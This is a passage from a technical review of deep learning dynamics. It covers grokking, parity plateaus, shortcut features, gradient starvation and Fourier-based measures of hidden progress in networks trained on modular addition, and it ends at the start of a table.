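The modular addition experiments are a problem for Millidge's account of grokking. Nanda and colleagues computed every gradient on the full training set, so there was no noise from sampling batches, yet their networks still generalized after about 10,000 epochs. They also used weight decay, which pulls the weights along the surface even where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Boursier and colleagues' theorem describes this pull, which involves no randomness. A random walk may still play a part in runs without weight decay, such as Power and colleagues' run on division.

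Noise can lengthen a plateau. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tested seven explanations for a plateau on another artificial task, including the idea that noise helps the network over a barrier. If the barrier explanation were right, noisier training should have sped up the escape from the plateau. Instead, adding noise by changing the learning rate slowed the escape 3.6-fold, and adding it by changing the batch size slowed it 1.8-fold, counted in tokens (the units of text a model reads). The learning rate affects more than noise, so the first result doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

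These parity tests make random search an unlikely explanation for parity plateaus in general, but none of them included a shortcut, which could change how the hard feature grows.

### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Another objection is that the sudden change is an artifact of the score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case about *emergent abilities*, which small language models lack and larger ones appear to gain all at once. Suppose an answer is m tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is

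$$\text{accuracy}=p^{\,m}.$$

For a five-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model improves steadily, but its accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the choice of metric, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when it counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a harsh enough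 metric.

Their argument is about models of increasing size, but it applies equally to a single model during training. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make a similar point about grokking, which often looks less striking when the curves show loss instead of accuracy. They also doubt that grokking matters much in practice.

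Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked language models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve only once the general training loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and scored each by its largest loss on any single token, a measure with no threshold. The models still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

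The objection is much weaker when the loss itself is flat. Schaeffer and colleagues show how a metric with a threshold can hide improvement when the loss falls smoothly. Cross-entropy has no threshold, and it stays flat on both parity and shortcut plateaus, so accuracy is not hiding an improvement that is visible in the loss. In the modular addition runs, training and test loss also both stayed flat from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 while the mechanism formed.

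Having enough test data still matters, because noise can make a slowly improving loss curve look flat. On the shortcut plateau, the average loss of a batch of 64 typically varies by about 0.08. Measuring the loss to within 0.001 would take more than 400,000 examples, so a very slow improvement could easily go unnoticed. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) avoids this problem by studying plateaus in the population loss, which has no sampling noise. It separately tracks the loss, the input directions to which the network responds, and the performance of a refitted readout. In the cases it analyzes, the network can learn the relevant directions during such a plateau, before its predictions use them effectively.

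## Why the hard feature keeps growing while the loss is flat

The parity experiments suggest that the hard feature grows steadily during a plateau. In theory, this growth comes from the gradient, which at the start of training is slightly larger on the inputs that belong to the parity than on the others. Training amplifies this difference, slowly at first and very fast at the end. A shortcut that the network has already learned slows this growth but doesn't stop it as long as the data contain counterexamples to the shortcut.

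### The Fourier gap

Consider a single neuron that adds up 51 inputs with equal weights, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU neuron). The label is x₁x₂x₃x₄. Barak and colleagues analyze this kind of neuron with the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output. The neuron responds only when more than half of its inputs are +1, so the population gradient on the weight of input i is

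$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{x_1+\dots+x_{51}>0\}\,\big].$$

For input 1, the product y·x₁ is x₂x₃x₄, because x₁ appears twice and cancels. For input 5, which is irrelevant, the product is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. The gradient on each input therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote of all 51 inputs correlates with a product of three inputs, if the input is relevant, or five, if it isn't. Both correlations are tiny, but the correlation with three inputs is larger, so the gradient has a size of about 0.00115 on each of the four relevant inputs and 0.00007 on each of the other 47.

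For k relevant inputs out of n, the gradient on a relevant input is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as on an irrelevant one, here about 16 times. The difference between these two sizes is the *Fourier gap*. It is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so adding two inputs to the parity makes it roughly n times smaller.

A gap this small is too small to see in a batch of 64 examples, where the gradient noise is about 0.09 per weight, or about 77 times the signal on a relevant input. Averaging the noise down to the size of the signal would take about 380,000 examples. Barak and colleagues prove that on the order of n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to identify the relevant inputs from the initial gradient alone.

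A full network can also provably learn the parity this way, but the proof uses batches of order n^k examples. With batches that large, the relevant inputs stand out after a single step. Training then freezes the hidden weights and updates only the readout, so the hidden weights have no long period of growth. The theorem shows that the information is in the gradient from the start, but small-batch training has to accumulate it over many steps.

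The calculation also depends on the starting weights. With equal weights and no offset, it works only for parities of even length, because the majority vote has no correlation with products of an even number of inputs. Barak and colleagues still trained networks to learn three-input parities from several kinds of random starting weights. They measured Fourier gaps in such networks and found them within a small constant factor of the majority vote's, but left a proof for general starting weights as an open problem.

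### Why the shortcut comes first

Now add a shortcut that is a parity of s inputs, while the hard feature is a parity of c other inputs. The label's correlation is 1 with the hard feature and 2λ − 1 with the shortcut. Write ξ_m for the majority vote's coefficient at a product of m inputs. Qiu and colleagues calculate the starting gradient for this case. The part that singles out each group of inputs has a size of about

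$$\text{shortcut: }\big(\lambda-\tfrac12\big)\,|\xi_{s-1}| \qquad\qquad \text{hard feature: }\tfrac12\,|\xi_{c-1}| .$$

The shortcut's signal is slightly weaker because the shortcut is sometimes wrong, but this is far outweighed by the gain from using fewer inputs. With 51 inputs, a shortcut of degree 4, a hard feature of degree 10, and λ = 0.9, the shortcut's signal is about 700 times as large as the hard feature's. With 21 inputs, close to the 20 that Qiu and colleagues used when they varied the shortcut's degree, it is still 25 times as large.

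The formula also gives the correlation strength λ at which the shortcut's signal overtakes the hard feature's. With 21 inputs and a hard feature of degree 10, a shortcut of degree 4 overtakes it at λ = 0.52 and one of degree 8 at λ = 0.77. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this crossover may partly explain why the hard feature is much slower to appear only when λ is above about 0.8. That could be right for a shortcut of degree 8, but for a simple shortcut the crossover comes at a λ far below 0.8.

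The shortcut can get ahead of the hard feature without growing at a faster rate. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, the hard feature is a product of two inputs and the shortcut is a third input. Both can grow by a similar percentage per step early in training, but the shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. This gives the shortcut a head start that compounds.

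### How growth stays hidden

The starting gradient explains which weights grow, but not why accuracy stays flat for so long and then jumps. Barak and colleagues explain this using a simplified network, the disjoint-PolyNet, whose training they can solve exactly. It divides the inputs into k blocks, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. The label is the product of one input from each block.

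Take four blocks of 100 inputs, with every weight starting at 1. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero on all the irrelevant weights, because each of their terms contains an unpaired input that averages to zero. On a relevant weight, the gradient pushes upward with a strength equal to the product of the other three relevant weights. All four start equal and stay equal, so each follows

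$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{3},\qquad w(0)=1 .$$

The quantity w⁻² then falls at a constant rate of 2, which gives

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}} .$$

The weights become infinite at t = ½, so training ends then in this model. Halfway through, at t = ¼, each has only reached 1.41. Doubling all four weights makes each of them grow eight times as fast, so most of the growth comes at the end.

Accuracy depends on how w compares with the noise from the other 99 inputs in a block, whose total is typically about 10 in size. If that total is smaller than w, the block's sum has the right sign. Otherwise its sign is a coin flip, and one coin flip among the four blocks is enough to make the final answer a coin flip. If q is the chance that the noise in a block is smaller than w, then

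$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,q^{4}.$$

The network gets 51% right when q⁴ = 0.02, or q = 0.376. If the noise follows a bell curve, q reaches this value at w ≈ 4.9, after 96% of the training time.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50.00% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 50.01% |
| 90% | 3.16 | 50.2% |
| 96% | 5.00 | 51.1% |
| 99% | 10.0 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 99.7% |

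The relevant weights have tripled by the time accuracy reaches 50.2%. Someone who knew which weights to look at could see this growth, and could even predict the end of training from the linear fall of w⁻².

The plateau theorem by Barak and colleagues generalizes this example. With n′ inputs per block and k ≥ 3, the share of the time left when the error reaches 49% is at most of order (n′)^(1−k/2). For k = 4 this is 1/n′, so 100 times as many inputs per block would cut that share from 4% to about 0.04%. The plateau is less extreme for shorter parities. For k = 3 and blocks of 100, the same calculation shows the error reaching 49% after about 71% of the time. The theorem covers only the half of runs in which the product of the relevant starting weights is positive.

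In this model, the error stays flat while the correlation loss, which equals −w⁴, falls from −1 to −4 in the first half of training. But the network's outputs are typically around 10,000 in size, so detecting that fall above the noise would take more than 10 million examples.

Barak and colleagues also prove that this network learns with batches of any size, even single examples. Their bound on the number of steps grows roughly as (n′)^(2k−1), which is 10¹⁴ in the example with blocks of 100. The bound guarantees that the network eventually learns, but it is far too loose to predict when. Ordinary networks are also more complicated than the PolyNet, because the inputs to a hidden neuron are not grouped in advance.

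The same multiplication can hide the hard feature's growth on a shortcut plateau. If the feature's effect on the output is a product of ten weights, and each weight has reached half its final size, the effect is only 1/1,024 of its final size. At λ = 0.9, a small effect of size r lowers the loss by about 0.18r. If the final effect is 5, the effect at this halfway point is about 0.005, which lowers the loss from 0.325 by less than 0.001.

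### What a learned shortcut does to the gradient

The hard feature also gets a weaker gradient once the network has learned the shortcut. With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient at the output is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong label. On the shortcut plateau, the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of λ. The gradient is therefore proportional to 1 − λ for each example on which the two features agree, and to λ for each counterexample.

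Weighting these by how common the examples are gives

$$\underbrace{\lambda(1-\lambda)}_{\text{agreeing examples}}+\underbrace{(1-\lambda)\lambda}_{\text{counterexamples}}=2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without a shortcut, an untrained network gives every label a probability of one half, so the total push is ½. The learned shortcut therefore shrinks the gradient on the hard feature by the factor

$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2}=4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

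At λ = 0.9, the counterexamples are a tenth of the data but provide half of the remaining gradient. Because the two groups contribute equally, the shortcut's own contributions to the gradient cancel. The rest of the network effectively trains on balanced data, but with a weaker gradient. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a network made up of two parts, one that has learned the shortcut to its optimum and one whose output is still close to zero.

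*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) focuses instead on the counterexamples' relative influence, which it says grows because the agreeing examples give less signal once a network has learned the shortcut. In capable models, it argues, this growth is enough to overcome the preference for simple features. The two accounts are compatible. At λ = 0.9, the counterexamples' share of the push on the hard feature rises from 10% to 50%, while the total push falls to 36% of what it was.

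The gradient noise also shrinks, but only by the square root of the same factor. At λ = 0.9, the signal falls to 36% and the noise to about 60%, so an equally clear signal takes about 2.8 times as many examples (1/0.36). This fits Qiu and colleagues' results on a fixed set of 40,000 parity examples, where final performance was much worse at high λ.

### Measured delays

If the hard feature grows at a rate proportional to its gradient, the time it needs after the network has learned the shortcut is multiplied by 1/(4λ(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.9, for example, the PolyNet's growth curve would keep its shape but take 2.8 times as long. The table compares this prediction with what Qiu and colleagues saw in their parity runs with fresh data.

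| λ | Factor 4λ(1 − λ) | Predicted time | Observed on parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1× | baseline |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.3× | little change |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8× | clearly slower |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25× | much slower, but learned completely |
| 1 | 0 | never | not tested |

The predicted delay is small up to about λ = 0.8, where it is 1.6-fold, and then rises steeply. The apparent threshold in the measurements may just be this steep rise. Qiu and colleagues describe the formula as consistent with their measurements but don't fit it to them, so the agreement is only qualitative.

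The factor can also explain why easier shortcuts cause longer delays. Suppose the hard feature would need 100 epochs on its own, and λ is 0.9. If the network learns the shortcut after 10 epochs, the growth that would have taken another 90 epochs takes 250, for a total of 260. If it learns the shortcut after 60 epochs, the total is about 171. Even a shortcut almost as hard as the hard feature should cause some delay, and Qiu and colleagues observed this too.

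The delay continues after the hard feature begins to affect the outputs. As the network's response to the hard feature grows, the best weight on the shortcut falls, and the gradient on the hard feature partly recovers. In Qiu and colleagues' formula for this recovery, the factor scaling the gradient rises from 0.36 toward a limit of 0.6 at λ = 0.9, and from 0.04 toward 0.2 at λ = 0.99. This is consistent with their observation that, for λ above 0.9, the networks kept improving more slowly even after their answers had started to change.

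The hard feature also has to outweigh the shortcut before any answers on counterexamples change. If the hard feature adds the same amount to the output for the correct label on every example, that amount has to reach about 1.4 at λ = 0.9 and 2.6 at λ = 0.99. Just before that point at λ = 0.9, the loss would have fallen from 0.325 to about 0.12, but accuracy on the counterexamples would still be 0%. In a real network this amount varies between examples, so some answers should change sooner.

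### When there are no counterexamples

At λ = 1 the factor is zero, and experiments do find that networks ignore the hard feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues. They joined a digit to a car or truck, as Qiu and colleagues later did, but in their pictures both halves predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the result. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks did not help.

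Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little gradient, so the other features get too little signal to develop. This effect is usually called *gradient starvation*. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed in a simplified model that a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features of different strength.

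They demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Then they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

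A penalty on the size of the network's outputs helped it learn the hard feature. The penalty keeps the network from becoming extremely confident, so examples it already classifies correctly continue to provide some gradient. This supports the explanation that confidence in the easy feature holds back the hard one.

Their theorem proves something slightly different, that strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to a weaker one when the two are coupled. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that they do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. The theorem also assumes a very wide network whose internal features barely change from their starting state. Barak and colleagues show that a network of modest width cannot represent all sparse parities with fixed features, so the theorem can't describe how the hard parity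 grows.

The factor is also never exactly zero, because the network never becomes completely certain of the shortcut. In the simplest model, the error on each example falls roughly as 1/t after t steps. The total push on the hard feature then grows as log t, so doubling it requires squaring the training time. Some of that push comes early, before the network has learned the shortcut. This might be why *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* could find networks that did use the photographs, by treating the top-ranked components in its analysis as the most important features.

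### How far the assumptions hold

The factor 4λ(1 − λ) depends on the network having learned the shortcut to exactly the right confidence. If it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of p instead, the same calculation gives a factor of

$$2\,[\lambda-(2\lambda-1)\,p\,].$$

At λ = 0.9, this factor is 0.68 when the network is only 70% confident in the shortcut and 0.22 when it is 99% confident. An overconfident network therefore learns the hard feature more slowly than the standard formula predicts. In the staircase data, networks learn both features together, so their confidence never settles at λ before they learn the hard feature, and no single factor applies.

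The assumption of two separate parts is harder to justify. Qiu and colleagues observed that different neurons took up the two features, but they say that proving this separation would be difficult. The separation matters because a neuron that has learned the shortcut has trouble learning the hard feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, the gradient on the hard feature's two inputs depends on how often those inputs determine whether the neuron switches on. If the neuron has a large weight on the shortcut, the shortcut almost always determines this, and the gradient nearly vanishes. A small network could end up with every neuron in this state and never learn the hard feature.

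LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a ReLU network whose two layers are trained together, without assuming separate parts or fixed internal features. They find that the growing shortcut suppresses the hard feature exponentially, rather than slowing it by a constant factor. But their theorem applies only to vanishingly rare counterexamples and a short training time, so it describes how a network gets onto a shortcut plateau but not how it leaves one.

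Simulations and a simplified model cover the case where counterexamples make up a constant share of the data. In the simulations, the shortcut weights first grew too large. Errors on counterexamples then outweighed errors on the examples where the two features agree, so the shortcut weights shrank, which let the hard feature grow. The neurons split into two separate groups, one for each feature. This supports the assumption by Qiu and colleagues, although the groups formed during training and were not there from the start.

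The simplified model describes a single neuron that has learned the shortcut and responds only weakly to the hard feature. In the convention used here, the hard feature then grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The first part is the same total push as before. The logarithm appears because one neuron carries both features, so learning the shortcut enlarges the output weight that the hard feature also uses. The larger weight reduces the delay. With a starting weight of 0.01, raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the hard feature take 4.7 times as long to catch up, compared with nine times if the gradient factor alone set the rate. The formula gives a growth rate of zero at λ = 0.5, where there is no shortcut, so it is unreliable for weak shortcuts. The simulated neurons specialized, so the version with separate parts may be closer to what happens in a real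 network.

Theory and practice also differ in batch size. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem needs batches larger than the number of inputs by at least several logarithmic factors, while Qiu and colleagues used batches of 64. At λ = 0.99, about 53% of such batches contain no counterexample. The average gradient still follows the formula, but half of the push on the hard feature comes in rare, strong bursts, which could make the finishing time vary more between runs.

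Other recent theory keeps at least one of the stronger assumptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the shortcut faster early in training, but only for networks with nearly fixed internal features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models training examples as players whose gradients reinforce one part of the network or another, and it assumes that these specialized parts exist. *Bias in Motion* (2024) solves a model of gradient training in which a strong spurious correlation produces the fastest phase of learning. It also shows that bias can rise and fall during training, so its starting and final values don't fully describe it.

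The order in which a network learns features can also depend on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer, in deep networks without nonlinearities. Gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first, with a pause before each. Spectral descent learns all the components at the same speed and finishes the weakest first because they have the least distance to cover. The calculations for parity and for the factor 4λ(1 − λ) assume that each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. An optimizer that rescales small gradients could therefore shorten the delay or prevent a clean shortcut plateau from forming.

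## Measures read from weights and Fourier spectra

If the gradient favors the hard feature's inputs from the start, the weights on those inputs should drift from their starting values long before the loss changes. Researchers have measured this drift directly, and have also converted weights and outputs into Fourier spectra, where a learned rule can appear as a few tall peaks. Most of these measures change during a plateau, but some require knowing the solution, and others also change in networks that never learn it.

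### The largest weight movement

Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

$$\rho(t)=\max_i\,|w_i(t)-w_i(0)| .$$

Computing ρ requires two copies of the weights and no knowledge of the task. On parity, ρ rose throughout the plateau in loss and accuracy.

The maximum works better than the total distance because most weights only move randomly. Suppose a layer has 5,000 weights and a few of them drift steadily. Random movement alone would make the largest of the 5,000 movements about 3.9 times the typical movement, and the total distance about 71 times the typical movement. A steady drift therefore stands out from the noise much sooner in the maximum.

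Wandering still makes ρ rise, so the control run on random labels is still needed. Barak and colleagues also did not model the shape of the curve, so we can't tell from its height at a given step how many steps remain.

They also plotted every weight of a single neuron with a sine activation. The relevant weights separated gradually from the rest, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones. In a network with ten neurons, different neurons learned the relevant inputs at different times. Since ρ is one number for the whole layer, it reflects only the neuron that is furthest ahead.

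### The Fourier gap during training

The Fourier gap at the start of training explains why the relevant weights drift. To see what happens to it later, Barak and colleagues computed a slightly looser version at successive points in training:

$$\Gamma(w)=\max_{i\in S}|g_i|-\max_{i\notin S}|g_i|,\qquad g_i=\mathbb E\big[\,y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\big].$$

S is the set of relevant inputs and σ′ is the slope of the neuron's activation. A positive Γ means the strongest gradient is on a relevant input, though the gradients on other relevant inputs may still be weaker than those on some irrelevant ones.

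This measure requires knowing S and the population gradient, which they computed by going through every possible input. There are 32,768 possible inputs with 15 bits, but about 10¹⁵ with 50.

In ten runs with a sine neuron, the gap was positive at the start and grew during training. The theorems do not predict this growth, because they apply to the gradient at the starting weights. The number of examples needed to spot a relevant input is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so if the gap becomes ten times as large, a hundredth of the examples will do.

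Barak and colleagues suspect that the gradient becomes biased as the weights drift, and that this is why training takes longer on larger problems than small-scale results would suggest.

The gap is already positive before the first training step, so a positive gap is not evidence of learning. Because it describes the next update to the weights, only its growth could count as progress.

### Adding numbers on a circle

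Nanda and colleagues could build more specific measures because they had worked out how their transformer adds modulo 113. They trained the one-layer model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1.

The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for a frequency k. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their sum, and going past a full turn takes care of the "modulo 113". In terms of sines and cosines, this is the school identity

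$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B,$$

whose products the attention and hidden layers compute. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big).$$

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies to separate the two clearly. The analyzed network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

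### Restricted and excluded loss

A two-dimensional Fourier transform splits the network's scores into 12,769 waves over the pairs (a, b). Only 20 of them belong to the sum a + b at the five key frequencies. Write f for the scores and Kf for the part made of these 20 waves. The two measures are

$$\text{restricted loss}=\ell(\text{constant}+Kf),\qquad \text{excluded loss}=\ell(f-Kf),$$

with the excluded loss taken on the training pairs.

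Restricted loss is low if the circular algorithm can do the task alone. Excluded loss is high if the network depends on that algorithm for its training answers. A memorized table should be spread over all 12,769 waves, so removing 20 of them should have little effect on it.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
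|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | near zero | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network moves from memorized answers to computed ones while its training loss stays the same. Test loss stays high because the memorized part still distorts the scores on new pairs. Weight decay then removes that part. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalize, and without regularization they never did.

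Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to track how unevenly the weights were distributed over frequencies. Calculating it requires the Fourier transform but no list of key frequencies. The coefficient rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping, so most of the early warning came from knowing which frequencies to follow.

Restricted accuracy is a poor substitute for restricted loss. Keeping only waves in a + b averages the scores of all pairs that have the same sum. A network that has only memorized its training data gives the right answer for 30% of those pairs, so the filtered scores favor that answer by a little under 3% of the original margin (0.3 × 10/113). By a rough calculation, this is enough to make most filtered answers correct, but too little to lower the loss much. Any five frequencies would have this effect, so restricted loss for a random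 set of five is a useful control.

### Choosing the frequencies afterwards

The obvious objection is that Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the fully trained network. They already knew which five of the 56 frequencies it ended up using, out of about 3.8 million possible combinations.

Selecting the key frequencies after training can make pure noise look like steady growth. If 56 quantities wander at random and someone picks the five that end up highest, those five will, on average, have risen steadily throughout. A plot of the key frequencies growing stronger would therefore be weak evidence of hidden progress.

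Restricted and excluded loss are more reliable because they test the network's answers at each checkpoint. A wave that grew by chance would improve the filtered answers only if it also had the right phase for every candidate sum. Similarly, the frequencies to remove are chosen in hindsight, but excluded loss is high at epoch 5,000 only if the network already depends on them.

These losses are still no use during a run, but later work suggests a partial workaround. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and they found that its starting weights largely determine which one.

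At the start, a neuron's weights contain every frequency, each with some phase φ in the input weights and some phase ψ in the output weights. All the frequencies grow at once, but those that start large and have 2φ − ψ close to a whole number of full turns grow fastest, and one soon outgrows the rest. In principle, one could therefore predict which frequencies are likely to dominate before training begins. Most of their experiments used all the pairs for training. Their proof assumes small starting weights and a squared activation instead of the usual ReLU, and it doesn't cover a transformer like Nanda and colleagues'.

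### Scores for concentration

Another way to avoid listing the key frequencies is to measure how concentrated a spectrum is, wherever its peaks lie. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) took such a score from physics, the *inverse participation ratio*:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(v)=\frac{\sum_f|\hat v_f|^4}{\big(\sum_f|\hat v_f|^2\big)^2},$$

where v̂ is the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights. Weights spread evenly over N coefficients score 1/N, and weights on a single coefficient score 1. A full Fourier transform splits a cosine wave into two mirrored coefficients, so a neuron tuned to one frequency then scores ½. Values from different papers are not always comparable for this reason.

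The paper found that the score starts to grow much faster around the onset of grokking. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) used the score to describe the weights of networks that generalize, and He and colleagues used it to track a grokking run.

He and colleagues find that, in that run, frequencies already grow at different speeds while the network is memorizing. At that stage the network has a distorted version of the Fourier solution, and weight decay later prunes the weaker frequencies. The problem is that concentration could therefore increase before the network has learned anything that works on new pairs.

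*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested whether a rise in this score predicts grokking. The score rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked. In one architecture, it crossed the alarm threshold in all five networks trained on random labels. In a transformer, it crossed the threshold before generalization in nearly every successful run, but it also crossed in all seven unsuccessful runs.

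The timing of the alarm was also uninformative. In the first architecture, the score crossed the threshold as soon as the baseline period ended, however long the experimenters made that period, as any steadily climbing number would. The inverse participation ratio therefore fails the specificity test, even though it rises early and needs no list of frequencies. Spectral entropy, a related score, needs the same control.

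The final value is not very informative about the path training took either. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reported average scores of 0.43 for a network that grokked modular addition and 0.53 for one that learned it steadily.

### When the rule uses other frequencies

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tried Fourier measures on other operations. They worked modulo 97, which gives 48 frequencies. Let μ_k and ν_k be the sizes of the cosine and sine parts of the weights at frequency k. *Fourier frequency density* is the share of these parts that exceed half of the largest:

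$$\mathrm{FFD}=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\Big(\mathbf 1\{\mu_k>\tfrac12\max\mu\}+\mathbf 1\{\nu_k>\tfrac12\max\nu\}\Big).$$

If only five frequencies matter, each with a sine and a cosine part, the density is 10/96, or about 0.1. The *Fourier coefficient ratio* measures how evenly each frequency is divided between sine and cosine:

$$\mathrm{FCR}=\frac1{48}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\min\!\Big(\frac{\mu_k}{\nu_k},\frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\Big).$$

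It is 1 if the two parts are always equal and 0 if one of them is always missing.

In the embedding weights, density fell for addition and subtraction while the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, density stayed at 1 and the ratio fell. Both fell for ab + b. Density also stayed flat for a² + ab + b², which the network failed to learn. A flat density curve can therefore occur whether or not the network learns the operation.

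The difference likely has a mathematical reason. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. A network could therefore multiply by using waves over the exponents. Such a wave spreads over all the ordinary frequencies when written as a function of the numbers themselves. The solution may therefore be as sparse as the one for addition, but in different coordinates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier theory, that a Fourier analysis of the weights assumes the Fourier basis suits the task.

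These measures also seem to give little warning. For the basic operations, the density or ratio curve bent at almost the same point as accuracy leveled off.

Even for addition, the algorithm can differ between networks. Furuta and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks without attention can add by algorithms that do not rely on the trigonometric identities above. He and colleagues' two-layer networks also depart from the clean circular algorithm. Each neuron adds its two inputs before applying the nonlinearity, so its contribution at frequency k carries the extra factor

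$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\Big),$$

where p is the modulus. For some pairs this factor is close to zero, and the frequency then contributes almost nothing. With all frequencies combined, the scores have a peak at the correct sum and two false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high.

Restricted loss would make such a network look better than it is. The filter keeps only waves in a + b, so it removes the false peaks, which depend on a alone or b alone, along with the noise. A fall in restricted loss is evidence that the scores contain waves in the sum, but it doesn't show which algorithm produces them.

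A measure of overall sparsity can also fail in a wide network. In He and colleagues' experiments, each neuron used one frequency, but the 512 neurons together covered all 11. The frequency density of the whole layer would probably stay high, even though the inverse participation ratio of each neuron would rise.

### Weights under a shortcut

So far, the data contained only the rule the network had to learn. When the data contains a shortcut, a measure can also respond to the wrong feature.

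Qiu and colleagues plotted the weights of individual neurons during their parity runs at λ = 0.9. In some neurons, the weights on the shortcut's four inputs grew rapidly early in training and stayed large. In others, no weights stood out at first, and those on the hard feature's ten inputs slowly diverged from the rest. Neurons in a four-layer network trained on staircase functions divided similarly, and hard-feature neurons in one layer relied mainly on hard-feature neurons in the layer below.

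They sorted the neurons by their weights late in training, so this measure also relies on hindsight. But the plots suggest that the neurons could be sorted earlier, because the ones that later learned the hard feature were the ones without an early spike on the shortcut's inputs.

The largest weight movement, ρ, would probably not reflect this slow growth. Qiu and colleagues did not plot ρ, so this is an inference from their weight plots and gradient formulas. The shortcut's inputs have by far the largest gradient at the start, so their weights determine ρ. When the correlation is strong, these weights also stay large after the network has learned the hard feature. If, for example, they have moved by 1 when the plateau begins, the hard feature's weights could grow from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing ρ.

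The curve would therefore rise as the network learned the shortcut, then stay flat during the hidden progress it was supposed to reveal. A control run on random labels would not correct this, because it would confirm only that the network had learned something, in this case the shortcut.

The shortcut also affects the weights on the hard feature's inputs, so looking only at those inputs is not enough either. Qiu and colleagues' formulas give the starting gradient for every group of inputs. The table applies them to 21 inputs with equal starting weights, and the signs show which way the weights are pushed.

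| Inputs | Push from the shortcut | Push from the hard feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
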